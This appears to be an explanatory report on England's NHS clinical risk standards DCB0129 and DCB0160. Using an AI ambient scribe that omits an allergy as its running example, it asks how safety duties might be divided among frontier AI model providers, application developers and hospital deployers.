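# Splitting safety assurance between AI developers and deployers: lessons from health IT

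## The two NHS standards and what they require

England's National Health Service (NHS) uses two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, to manage the risk that software will harm patients. DCB0129 binds the manufacturer, the organisation that designs, assembles or adapts a health IT system before it goes into service. DCB0160 binds the deployer, which the standard calls the health organisation. This is the hospital, general practice or care provider that uses the system. Each must look for ways the system could harm a patient, reduce the risks it finds, and record why it considers the result safe enough to use.

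*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2012 review of national health IT safety programmes, which found that England's was the longest standing and best developed, ahead of those in Canada and the United States. England's experience is relevant outside medicine because companies that sell frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and the organisations that use it face much the same problem. The seller understands the model and the user understands the work it is used for, so explaining an accident may require both. It is an open question whether the NHS's way of dividing safety work would also suit frontier AI.

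### Software that can harm without being a medical device

European device law, which applied in the UK when the NHS drew up its standards, covers products that their makers intend for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Much hospital software has no such purpose. *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) gives the electronic health record as the obvious example. A record system stores and displays information but does not diagnose, yet a clinician who reads a wrong or incomplete record may give the wrong treatment. White, a named author of both standards, was at the time a safety engineer at NHS Digital, the health service's national IT body.

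In one of White's examples, a general practitioner sees a patient react badly to a drug and enters the reaction in the practice's system, which copies it to a national summary record. If the patient later goes to an emergency department, staff can check the summary and avoid the drug. But if the first system fails to save the entry, or attaches it to someone else's record, the emergency doctor sees no allergy and may prescribe the same drug again. The software can harm the patient only indirectly, through a professional who had reason to trust what was on the screen.

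Habli and colleagues describe a review of 850 health IT events that staff reported to NHS Digital between 2005 and 2011. In 68% of them the failure was hazardous, and 3% involved actual harm to patients, including three deaths. Staff under-report such events, so the figures show that harm occurs but not how often. Health IT also prevents harm. Electronic prescribing, for instance, eliminates misread handwriting, but it introduces unsafe shortcuts and alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss warnings because there are so many.

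White points to a second gap in device law, which explains more about the form of the NHS standards than the first does. Device law concentrates on the product when its maker puts it on the market. It largely doesn't cover what a hospital then does with the product, including how the hospital sets it up and who uses it.

### How England came to have two standards

In 2004 the NHS was in the middle of its National Programme for IT, a centrally funded effort to supply hospitals and general practices with electronic systems. The agency in charge, NHS Connecting for Health, found no safety standard for health IT that it could apply. It says in Health Business' *Safety first for NHS IT systems* that it borrowed the principles of IEC 61508, a generic standard for safety-critical electronic systems. From 2005, a central group of clinicians and safety engineers had to accept a system's safety documents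 before the system could be used under the programme.

Those documents had to deal with the product in its context of use, much of which the supplier couldn't control. Maureen Baker, the doctor who led the agency's safety work, gave examples in an interview, Digital Health's *Safety first* (2013). Staff might lack training, the network might go down, or a scanned image might come up at too low a resolution. Baker's team came to think of safety as a relay baton that the manufacturer carries during development and the hospital takes on delivery. Baker said one practical result was a pair of standards, one for manufacturers and one for hospitals.

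In 2008, White recounts, international committees drafted two specifications, one on the manufacture of health software and one on its deployment and use. Neither won the 75% of member votes it needed to become an international standard, but England adopted both. *Clinical Safety Assurance*, a chapter of guidelines for general practitioners, dates their issue to August 2009, under the names DSCN 14/2009 for suppliers and DSCN 18/2009 for health organisations. The international drafting had left them nearly unreadable, and Baker described colleagues later condensing some 80 pages of guidance to about 20.

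The current texts, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. The main change that year brought medical devices into scope. Record systems had begun to include risk calculators and decision algorithms, some of which count as devices, and the NHS wanted one analysis to cover everything a system does. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the standards apply to device software that forms part of a health IT system (for example, a drug interaction checker inside a prescribing system), but not to the software embedded in an insulin pump or to standalone software devices.

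### The process both standards share

The manufacturer and the deployer follow the same sequence of steps. Suppose, for example, that a hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) buys an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A patient mentions a penicillin allergy, but the scribe's draft leaves it out, and the doctor approves the draft without noticing. Some weeks later, a colleague who relies on the note prescribes a penicillin.

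Long before that clinic, the scribe's maker and the trust should each have written a clinical risk management plan and named a clinical safety officer. NHS England's guidance for general practices requires this officer to be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. Each organisation then sets the scope of its analysis by defining what the system does and in what care setting. For the scribe, this might be drafting notes in adult outpatient clinics for a doctor to check. White insists on this step because, without a defined use, nobody can work systematically through the ways the system might fail.

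The next step is to look for hazards. Both standards define a hazard as "a potential source of harm to a patient". Teams usually look for hazards in workshops, going through the system's functions one by one and asking what would happen if each failed or someone misused it. In the example, the hazard is a note that omits an allergy the patient reported. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing critical information first among the clinical hazards for buyers to consider.

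Clinical risk combines the severity of the harm a hazard could cause with the likelihood that the harm will occur. In Habli and colleagues' example of a prescribing system, the hazard is that a patient receives more than the intended dose, and the associated risk is the likelihood that the overdose leaves the patient with a permanent, life-changing incapacity. An allergic reaction to penicillin can kill, so the scribe's omission rates high on severity even if very few omissions end in death. To estimate the likelihood, the team has to know how often the scribe drops an allergy, how often the doctor misses the omission, and how often somebody later prescribes from the note without asking the patient or looking elsewhere. The scribe's maker can measure the first of these, but the other two depend on the hospital.

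The organisation compares its estimate with criteria it set beforehand, usually in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. If the risk is too high, it looks for controls. White observes that controls in health IT can seldom make the harm less severe, so most make it less likely. For example, the scribe's maker might have the software compare every draft with the allergies already on the patient's record, and the trust might forbid doctors to file a draft they have not read. A control can also create a new hazard, such as a warning that appears so often that doctors stop reading it.

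Once the controls are in place, the team estimates the remaining risk, called the residual risk. If this is still above the limit and no further control is practicable, the organisation may go ahead only if the clinical benefits outweigh the risk. Habli and colleagues say this could happen when an old system is replaced with a new one, because the danger is temporarily high and the benefits come later.

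Before release, the organisation reviews all of this work and checks that the controls exist and do what the analysis assumed. Monitoring begins once the system is live. Both standards require a process for handling safety incidents, so that an organisation that learns of a missing allergy can correct it and check whether its earlier reasoning still holds. Baker's baton is slightly misleading here, because the manufacturer must keep monitoring after the trust has taken delivery, and both share responsibility for the life of the system.

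The results are recorded in two documents, both approved by the clinical safety officer. The hazard log is a running record of the hazards, their risk ratings and their controls. The clinical safety case report presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting at a given time. Habli and colleagues explain that the log is not enough on its own because the evidence in it is rarely conclusive, so somebody has to set out why it is sufficient.

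### One supplier's case and many local ones

Habli and colleagues describe the NHS process as consistent with ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, sets out where they differ. ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers and covers harm to users as well as patients, whereas the two NHS standards cover only harm to patients. ISO 14971 requires clinical expertise on the risk team but not a clinical safety officer. The most important difference for the division of labour is that a manufacturer working under ISO 14971 may keep its risk file private if it tells customers about the residual risks, whereas under DCB0129 it must give the deployer its clinical safety case report.

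The manufacturer gives every customer the same safety case report, but each trust has to assess the product again for its own clinics, staff and connected systems. A scribe bought by fifty trusts should therefore have one safety case from the manufacturer and fifty local ones. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* shows how a supplier expects this to work. The trust records which of the company's safety documents it has reviewed, then keeps its own hazard log with local factors and controls. A national risk assessment does not remove the local duty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some online triage systems for general practice came with one, but NHS England's guidance still held each practice responsible for understanding the risks and operating the system safely.

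Clause 2.5.1 of DCB0160 links the two standards by requiring a health organisation that is buying a system to make sure that the manufacturer and the product comply with DCB0129. In principle, a supplier that has skipped its own analysis therefore loses the sale, whether or not DCB0129 legally binds it directly. The check also passes the supplier's reasoning to the people who must build on it.

That second function matters because a manufacturer's safety case often relies on transferred controls, which are safety measures that another organisation must carry out. The scribe's maker very probably rated the risk from the missing allergy as acceptable on the assumption that a doctor reads every draft. Only the trust can make that true, by training its doctors and giving them time to read. NHS England's scribe guidance tells buyers to ensure that users review and approve outputs before anyone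 acts on them, and names over-reliance by users as a risk that needs mitigation. A trust that files the supplier's report unread has, at most, formally met the procurement check, and may not know that the product's safety depends on its own staff.

NHS England helps buyers of ambient scribes by keeping a registry of suppliers and the evidence each has submitted. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that the submissions are complete, so the trust still has to judge whether a safety case is adequate.

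### Three organisations behind one note

The standards are written for a maker and a buyer, but the scribe in the example also involves a third company. The maker has not trained its own language model. Its product sends each consultation transcript to another company's frontier model over an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's, and the model returns the draft note. The company that trained the model and offers it to others is the model provider. The company that built the scribe on that model is the application developer, and under DCB0129 it is the manufacturer. The hospital trust is the deployer.

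Both standards apply to AI scribes. NHS England's scribe guidance asks trusts to complete the DCB0160 documents and to ensure that the supplier has completed DCB0129. It adds that a scribe that summarises, rather than only transcribing, probably also qualifies as a medical device. The guidance also warns that externally hosted models carry risk because the buyer lacks control over how they process and handle data. The application developer has much the same problem, since it also rents the model.

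NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* names AI and ambient voice technology among the newer products whose risks the "current standards", which date from 2018, "do not adequately address". The review included 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers between January and July 2025. All of the groups identified important gaps, including AI governance, but they also concluded that no existing standard could replace the two. A public consultation followed, with a closing date of 11 September 2026 according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* entry for DCB0129. NHS England's consultation questionnaire asks whether the standards should cover integration with third-party systems and accountability for risks that can pass from one system to another.

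Any of the three organisations could cause the omitted allergy. The provider's model may drop a passing remark when it condenses a twenty-minute conversation. The developer may have written instructions that ask for a short note and never mention allergies, or the trust may have booked its clinics so tightly that nobody reads the drafts. DCB0129 and DCB0160 require the developer and the trust to find such hazards, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reassess it when the system changes. The model provider sells the same model to insurers and software firms and may never learn that a hospital is using it. It has no obvious role in the scheme, and the case for applying the NHS division of duties to frontier AI depends on finding a role for it.

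## Who must identify the hazards

Both the scribe's maker and the hospital trust must look for hazards. The two standards describe this duty in similar terms, but a few differences in wording determine who should have foreseen the missing allergy and who should have acted on it.

### What each side must look for

Clauses 4.2 and 4.3 of DCB0129 require the manufacturer to identify hazards in light of the product's purpose. DCB0160 gives the deployer a similar duty that also covers the place where the system will run, the people who will use it and its introduction.

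| | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Deployer (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Must first define | The system's clinical scope and intended use (4.2) | The same, plus the operating environment and the users (4.2.3) |
| Must then identify | Known and foreseeable hazards of the intended use, in normal and fault conditions (4.3) | Hazards of introducing the system and of using it in that environment (4.3.1) |
| Must pass on or obtain | Its clinical safety case report, for the deployer (3.5.3) | Assurance that the manufacturer and product comply with DCB0129 (2.5.1) |

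In fault conditions, something has broken. For example, the network might drop halfway through a consultation, so the scribe loses the rest of the conversation. In normal conditions, the software works as designed but can still put a patient at risk. The missing allergy is hard to place in either group, because summarising means leaving things out and an error log wouldn't show the omission of a passing remark as a failure. Clause 4.3 covers both conditions, so the maker can't exclude the hazard by calling it ordinary behaviour.

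The maker's duty extends only to the intended use. If the maker specified adult outpatient clinics, its analysis need not cover a children's ward where a parent does most of the talking, or a consultation through an interpreter. A trust that uses the scribe in those settings has no analysis from the maker to rely on. It should discover this when it defines its environment and users under clause 4.2.3.

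The word "introducing" covers hazards that have little to do with product defects. Before the trust bought the scribe, the doctor who heard about the allergy also wrote the note. Now the software writes the note and the doctor checks it, which is a different task and easier to do carelessly. The maker can foresee this in general terms, but only the trust can find out how its doctors used to take notes and which of their undocumented habits protected patients.

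### How the maker's findings reach the trust

Clause 3.5.3 requires the maker to share its clinical safety case report. NHS guidance for developers describes this as presenting their findings to the adopter. NHS guidance for deployers adds that they have a right to ask for the report, which covers the risks, the controls built into the system and any transferred controls.

Under clause 6.3.1, the manufacturer does not have to implement a control that is another organisation's responsibility. It can therefore count that control in its analysis before anyone has put it in place.

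The scribe's maker probably relies in this way on a doctor reading every draft. The trust's clinical safety officer has to find that assumption in the report, enter the doctor's reading as a control in the trust's own hazard log, assign someone to it and check that doctors do it. If the officer misses the assumption, or enters the control but nobody carries it out, the maker's log still lists the hazard as controlled. Neither clause 3.5.3 nor clause 6.3.1 requires the trust to confirm that it has adopted the control, so nothing prompts the maker to revisit its assumption.

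### A safety case that passed on nine hazards

The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB)'s *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) is an example of such a transfer. The PRSB develops standards for what patient records should contain, and this document is the safety report for the information a general practitioner sends when referring a patient. The PRSB followed DCB0129's approach to hazards but could not apply it in full because it had not made any software. It expected software suppliers to apply DCB0129 to their own products, and the organisations deploying those products to apply DCB0160.

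The report lists 34 hazards. For 25 of them, it gives causes, a clinical impact, mitigations and a residual risk score. The other nine appear in a section headed "Hazards transferred to implementation", which leaves them to system developers and implementers because they fall outside the project's scope. Each of these nine entries has a description, a cause, a clinical impact and a score, but none includes a mitigation or names the organisation that should deal with the hazard. Six have scores of 4 or 5, which the report's key defines as unacceptable.

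One of the two hazards with a score of 5 concerns allergies. Clinical systems store diagnoses and allergies as codes. If a clinician records an allergy using a code for a diagnosis, prescribing software that looks for the substance itself can't use the record, and the prescriber may get no warning. The PRSB's entry for this hazard describes how it arises but doesn't show whether the record system's supplier, the prescribing system's supplier or the hospital should fix it.

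The summary gives the scores of the hazards that the PRSB dealt with itself. It also notes that "certain hazards" were implementation matters but omits their scores, so someone who read only the summary would not learn how serious the nine were.

The PRSB kept the full hazard log in a document separate from its report, with guidance for developers and implementers. It wrote that this guidance should become requirements for implementation, but did not say who would do this. Its compliance table marks monitoring after deployment as unnecessary for a professional standard, so a supplier or hospital could have ignored all nine hazards without the PRSB finding out.

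A manufacturer with a finished product and a known customer should be able to do better than a body that writes standards for a whole health service. Still, other reports follow the same practice. The *Transfers of care clinical safety case report*, a sister document on hospital discharge, has a section with the same heading. The hazards and proposed mitigations in PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) are again for system suppliers. Guidance for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, updated in July 2026, recommends that "system suppliers and health organisations" reduce the risks flagged in its safety case, but does not divide the work between them.

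### The missing allergy in two hazard logs

For the scribe, the hazard is that a later prescriber relies on a record that lacks a usable warning about an allergy the patient reported. The maker and the trust might fill in their logs as follows.

| Cause | Maker's log | Trust's log |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out a passing remark | A second check searches the transcript for allergies and compares them with the draft. Owner: maker's engineering lead | Staff report omissions to the maker. Owner: trust's clinical safety officer |
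| The maker's instructions to the model ask for a short note and don't mention allergies | Every draft has an allergy heading that can't stay blank. Owner: maker's product lead | No entry: the trust can't see the instructions |
| The microphone misses the remark | The software warns of poor sound. Owner: maker's engineering lead | Staff test the scribe in the rooms where they will use it. Owner: clinic manager |
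| The doctor approves the draft unread | Transferred control: a doctor reads every draft. Owner: the trust | Doctors receive training, and a colleague compares a sample of notes with transcripts. Owner: lead consultant |
| Appointments are too short to allow reading | No entry: the maker doesn't know the timetable | Managers lengthen appointments in clinics that use the scribe. Owner: outpatient manager |
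| The allergy is in the note but not in the coded list that prescribing software checks | Perhaps no entry: it depends on the trust's other systems | Doctors enter new allergies in the coded list themselves. Owner: lead consultant |

The entry for unread drafts has to appear in both hazard logs. If it is missing from the trust's log, the control is lost, even though both logs look complete.

Working through the causes also shows how a plausible control can fail. A scribe that compares its draft with the allergies already on the patient's record will catch some omissions, but not an allergy the patient is mentioning for the first time. Another control is a compulsory allergy heading, similar to one the PRSB proposed for referrals, where a clinician with no allergies to record must choose between "no known allergies" and "no information available". If a scribe filled in "no known allergies"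 whenever it detected no mention of an allergy, the note would be false rather than just incomplete. It would be safer for the scribe to mark the heading as not discussed and leave the doctor to complete it.

Even where both logs have an entry, the two teams may mean different things by it. The consultancy Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) found that organisations fill in the columns for existing controls and initial clinical risk in very different ways. The standard doesn't define an existing control, though the implementation guidance describes it as a measure that is already in place and will remain after the system goes live. One team might count the doctor's reading as an existing control because doctors have always answered for their notes, while another might call it a new control because no doctor had to proofread a machine's draft before. The first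 team would start with a lower estimate of the risk and have less reason to reduce it.

### Whether two analyses are better than one

The argument for two analyses is that each organisation knows things the other can't easily find out. The maker can run its scribe on thousands of recorded consultations and count how often its notes omit an allergy, while a single trust would see too few cases to measure this. The trust knows which clinics run late, which doctors are new and what other software reads the note. With only one analysis, either the maker would have to guess how fifty hospitals work or the trusts would have to guess how the product works.

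The obvious drawback is duplication, because fifty trusts using the same scribe will write much the same things about it. Participants in NHS England's focus groups asked for less duplication between the standards, and NHS England has asked in its consultation questionnaire how to apply them better where several organisations deploy similar technology. Some of the repetition is useful. The trust's entry on unread drafts repeats the maker's, but without it no one at the trust would be responsible for the control. It is much less useful for fifty trusts to speculate separately about causes inside a product that none of them can inspect. The maker could analyse those causes once for everybody, which would leave the trusts more time for their own clinics.

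Templates save time too, but they let an organisation produce a safety case without looking for hazards. NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety documentation* offers templates that organisations may "use and rebrand", along with a generic hazard log for online and video consultations, which it warns is for reference only and not definitive. The supplier's template in Concentric Health's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report* has blanks for the customer's name in prewritten sentences. These commit the customer's clinical safety officer to approving a hazard log before deployment, and the customer to reviewing it every year. A conscientious trust can use these sentences as a checklist, but a hurried one could fill in its name without doing the work they describe.

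The PRSB began its referral report by adapting an earlier hazard log, and the report shows signs of copying. The introduction to its compliance table still refers to an emergency care discharge project. More seriously, the report gives the same cause, word for word, for a referral reaching the wrong department and for a referral arriving late. It therefore lists misdirected referrals without explaining how one might happen, and the mitigations it proposes for them don't address a stated cause.

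Hazard workshops are meant to prevent this by making people think about the specific system they are assessing. The *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) of TEWV, an NHS mental health trust in north-east England, includes sections on the workshop, who attends it and the method of analysis. Attendance matters because people tend to find the hazards of their own work. The PRSB consulted patients, suppliers and many professions on the referral standard, but the only hazard workshop its report records was a 90-minute online meeting of three general practitioners. If only doctors attended a workshop on the scribe, they might well think of the unread draft but miss the coded list.

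The coded list shows a weakness that better templates or less repetition would not fix. The scribe's maker may know nothing about the trust's prescribing software, and the trust may not realise that the scribe produces plain text, which that software can't use. Two careful teams working separately could each assume that the other had dealt with the connection between the scribe and the software. NHS England's focus groups named complex system interactions and collaboration across organisations among the gaps in the current standards.

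A newer international standard, ISO 81001-1, divides the work among more roles. According to *Pathways, technology and the patient* (Togneri MacMahon and Richardson, 2023), it distinguishes the developer from an integrator, who connects the system to the organisation's other technology, and an implementer, who fits it into clinical work and trains the staff. The integrator must pass on any hazards found while making the connections. This gives someone the specific job of checking the connection between the scribe and the prescribing software, whereas under DCB0160 the trust has to make sure that someone does so.

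### A written agreement between the parties

IEC 80001-1, an international standard first published in 2010, covers hospital networks with connected medical devices, such as bedside monitors that share a network with email and accounting. The combination can cause a fault even if the monitor and the network each work properly. The standard places overall responsibility on the hospital but also provides for a "responsibility agreement", one or more documents that together fully define the responsibilities of everyone involved.

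ISO's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical device* (2014) explains how to draw up such an agreement. It is made between the hospital, the device manufacturers and the IT suppliers, and should cover the whole life of the network. For a software upgrade, for instance, it would specify who notifies whom, when and with what information, and how the other side should respond. The hospital can also use it to obtain more information from a manufacturer when the standard documents don't meet its needs. According to the guidance, the parties must be "explicitly aware and accepting of their responsibilities".

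The handover from DCB0129 to DCB0160 lacks a step in which the trust accepts its responsibilities. Under the NHS standards, the maker issues a report and the trust ought to read it. Under a responsibility agreement, the trust would sign a commitment that its doctors will read every draft, and the maker would have this commitment before relying on that control. The parties could also settle who is responsible for the coded list by adding the prescribing system's supplier to the agreement, since ISO's guidance allows more than two parties. Signing would not give doctors time to read the drafts, but a manager asked to sign is more likely to ask whether they have it.

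Few hospitals seem to have used the standard. For a master's dissertation, *Risk Management Process for Physiological Monitors on a Medical IT Network*, Fitzgerald (2017) sent a questionnaire to 90 IT and clinical engineering managers in Irish hospitals, and 27% replied. Of those, 96% had medical devices on their networks, but only 5% were very aware of IEC 80001-1 and none reported that their organisation had assessed itself against it. The three main obstacles they named were lack of knowledge of the standard, unclear roles and responsibilities, and governance of the network. One respondent described two departments of the same hospital constantly arguing along the lines of "From this cable onward is Clinical Engineering's responsibility".

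Such a small survey in one country can't establish how common responsibility agreements are, and Fitzgerald did not count them. But it suggests that hospitals found it hard to adopt a standard for clarifying roles because their roles were unclear. Togneri MacMahon and Richardson also report that health organisations have struggled to implement the standard. *IT risk management of medical devices*, a summary of a study in BMJ Health & Care Informatics, attributes the difficulty to the standard's perceived complexity and its lack of concrete measures.

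Hospitals that did apply the standard generally found it useful. Fitzgerald describes a German team that tried it on a chain of devices at an intensive care bedside, found eleven risks that could have affected patients, and addressed them all. A Canadian long-term care unit applied it to an alarm system after a safety incident and found problems with staffing and usability as well as with the devices. Researchers in the BMJ Health & Care Informatics study turned the standard into a catalogue of 49 specific measures, and an Austrian hospital carried out 78% of those selected for a three-month trial. Its staff mostly rated the work as low in complexity. These were small trials by willing organisations, and none tested the responsibility agreement on its own. They suggest that hospitals find real hazards when they examine connected systems systematically, but need concrete instructions before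 they will attempt it.

The second edition of IEC 80001-1 appeared in 2021. Under the final draft, IEC's *Safety, effectiveness and security in the implementation and use* (2021), a health organisation may assign responsibility for risk management to a supplier but remains accountable for the process. The published text, BSI's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021), has a clause on assigning roles, responsibilities and accountabilities. According to Johner Institute's *DIN EN IEC 80001-1*, a consultancy's critique, the new edition requires the organisation to involve its suppliers and recommends a risk analysis workshop that includes medical staff, administrators and users. Involving all these groups would bring into one analysis much of the knowledge that the NHS standards divide between two analyses.

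Johner Institute nevertheless found many of the requirements, such as one to ensure "a communication mechanism", too abstract to check, and thought earlier editions were more helpful. In a survey reported in 2026 by the trade publication DHInsights, a third of respondents named unclear ownership, fragmented responsibility and weak coordination between departments as the greatest obstacle to securing connected medical devices. If a trust wants its scribe supplier to sign a list of transferred controls, with a named owner for each, it will probably have to write that list into the purchase contract.

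## Who accepts the risk that remains

Even if the maker and the trust both do their hazard work well, the scribe will still omit some allergies, and neither the maker's second check nor a tired doctor will catch every omission. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to use the scribe with patients.

Under both standards, each organisation compares the residual risk (clause 6.1.4) with criteria it has written itself (clause 3.2.1). Clause 2.2.2 of DCB0160 then requires the deployer's top management to authorise the deployment and accept the residual risk on the organisation's behalf. Clause 2.2.2 of DCB0129 only requires the manufacturer to define levels of authorisation, meaning who in the company may approve what. Only the trust's leaders therefore have to accept the risk of the missing allergy.

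At RDaSH, an NHS trust covering Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, the chief executive or the director of health informatics is responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Either would probably depend heavily on the clinical safety officer, who knows the hazard log much better. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* points out that accountability still stays with top management, as in other safety-critical industries, although people often assume that the officer is personally accountable.

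### The risk matrix

The safety case for the NHS's Core Information Standard includes a five-by-five matrix that shows what such criteria look like:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
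| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Severity depends on both the injury and the number of patients harmed. One death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". A severe injury from which the patient should soon recover is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. The likelihood categories are defined only in words. "Very high" means certain or almost certain, "medium" means possible, and "very low" means negligible or nearly so.

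A score of 1 needs no further action. A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the organisation may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, so the organisation must eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk.

Other organisations use other scales. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), a general matrix that a trust may adapt, multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, giving results of up to 25. A score of 5 is a moderate risk on that scale but the worst possible in the Core Information Standard's matrix. A trust that copied a score from its supplier's hazard log without checking which scale it used could badly misjudge the risk it was accepting.

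### Hazards that start low and risks that stay high

Under clause 5.1.2, the control requirements don't apply to a hazard whose initial risk is acceptable. This saves effort on trivial hazards, but it means that whether the requirements apply depends on what counts as initial risk.

The NHS defines residual risk, in a passage Safehand quotes, as the risk after taking account of any "retained risk control measures", but it doesn't define "retained". Safehand also finds the idea of an existing control hard to apply over time. The decision to go live depends on the residual risk, which the team estimates by including controls it hasn't introduced yet. Once the team introduces them, they would seem to become existing controls and lower the initial risk, although common sense suggests that only the residual risk should fall. Safehand's convention is to treat as existing only the controls that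 the clinical setting and the product's intended use already provide, such as professional training and common practice, and to treat all others as additional.

Hazard logs would be more consistent if everyone followed this convention, but clause 5.1.2 could still allow a log to omit a control for the missing allergy. If the maker's team counted the doctor's reading as common practice, it could rate the initial risk as acceptable and stop there. Its log might then not list the reading as a transferred control, and the trust would have no warning that the product's safety depended on it.

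Under clause 6.2, the organisation weighs a residual risk that stays too high against the system's clinical benefits. For the scribe, these might include fuller notes and a doctor who looks at the patient instead of the keyboard. A saving on typing costs isn't a clinical benefit in itself, though a trust might argue that it pays for more appointments. The organisation usually wants the system, so it can easily be too lenient. The benefits are also spread over every patient in the clinic, while the harm falls on the few with an allergy.

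### The same hazard in one practice and in five hundred

The matrix does not specify a time period or number of patients for its likelihood categories, but some examples in the Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Risk Matrices*, express likelihood per year at one site. For software with many customers, the choice of unit can determine whether a risk is acceptable.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that one scribe-written note in 50,000 leads to a severe allergic reaction from which the patient soon recovers. A general practice that writes 20,000 notes a year should expect 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4 cases a year, or one every two and a half years. If the maker has 500 customers of this size, they write 10 million notes a year between them, and it should expect 200 cases, or about four a week. The Core Information Standard's matrix gives three different answers:

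| What the team counts | Expected harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One note | 1 in 50,000 | Very low | Considerable | 2, tolerable |
| One practice for a year | 0.4 cases | Medium | Considerable | 3, undesirable |
| All 500 practices for a year | 200 cases | Very high | Major, because it affects several patients | 5, unacceptable |

The practice's score is debatable. If cases occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 33%. That fits "possible", but a practice that called it "low" would score the risk at 2. The result doesn't depend on the patients' recovery, because if every reaction were fatal, the severity would rise by one category in each row but the three scores would stay the same.

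A patient deciding whether to allow the scribe into one appointment would care most about the risk per note, which is the same in all three rows. The total matters more when deciding what a fix is worth. A software change that halved the rate would prevent 100 reactions a year across all customers, but only one every five years in a single practice. The change could be well worth the money for the maker but look like poor value to each practice considering its own patients.

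The practice also could not easily discover the rate itself. It would expect only four cases in ten years, and its staff would have to trace each one to a line missing from an old note. The maker could see the pattern much sooner if its customers reported what they found.

Under clause 2.2.2 of DCB0160, 500 practices therefore each accept an expected 0.4 cases, but nobody has to accept the total of 200. The maker must still judge its residual risk, but if it follows the note when counting cases, it can reach a score of 2 without considering that total.

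### The case for acceptance by the deployer

There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the final decision to the deployer. It has three premises:

1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the setting in which people use the system.
2. The deployer knows that setting better than the manufacturer does.
3. The deployer answers to the patients whom the system might harm.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the setting. If a pharmacist asks every patient about allergies before dispensing, a note that omits an allergy will seldom lead to a reaction. The same omission is more dangerous in an out-of-hours service where a doctor who has never met the patient prescribes from the record. The answer also depends on factors beyond any one setting. How often the scribe omits an allergy depends largely on the product, and the total harm depends on how many customers the maker has.

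The deployer knows its setting better, but it also needs information about the product. The maker's safety case report supplies some of this, but the maker can share only what it has found out. If the maker has never measured how often its scribe omits an allergy that a patient mentions for the first time, the trust's leaders are accepting a risk that nobody has estimated.

Acceptance also means little if the deployer couldn't realistically have refused. A large trust can insist on changes, or on an indemnity that makes the supplier cover the cost of claims. A small practice offered a standard contract may have to take the product as it is or go without. The application developer may be in a similar position with the company that supplies the underlying model. The law firm commentary *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, from A&O Shearman, notes that developers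 may try to disclaim liability to their customers, but remain exposed if they can't pass what is left to the model supplier. A scribe maker that can't do so has a strong reason to push the risk towards the practice.

The law supports the claim that the deployer answers to patients. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI in England and Wales. The statement is guidance and does not bind the courts. The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust using AI diagnostic tools keeps a non-delegable duty of care, which means it remains responsible even if it gives the work to someone else. The trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, adds that a trust found liable may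 seek a contribution from the developer if the developer was at fault.

The trust's leaders accept the risk on behalf of the organisation, but the person with the allergy bears it, and answering to patients after an injury is different from asking them beforehand. In its consultation, NHS England asks to what extent, "if at all", organisations should inform or engage the public in how the two standards keep technology safe, which suggests that patients have had little part in it so far. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, assume that patients should ideally be able to refuse AI, but observe that a patient's right to choose a treatment doesn't clearly extend to the tools a clinician uses. Individual consent would also be a weak safeguard if the patient knew no more about the omission rate than the trust did. Patients could have more influence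 by helping to set the trust's acceptability criteria.

The three premises justify giving the deployer a veto, so that a trust can reject a scribe that is unsafe in its own clinics, but they don't justify excusing the maker, because only the maker can weigh the total residual risk across all its customers. A revised DCB0129 could require the maker's top management to accept that risk. Since 5 February 2026 the law has allowed information standards to bind IT providers as well as health bodies, and NHS England says future revisions are likely to use such powers.

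### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Top management may formally accept the risk while a doctor takes the blame when something goes wrong. The maker relies on the trust to provide a human check, and the trust relies on the doctor to carry it out. If the draft omits the allergy, the doctor who approved it has made the most visible mistake.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will absorb liability for errors they can barely control, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Lawton, who is head of clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declares a competing interest as someone who could bear this liability.

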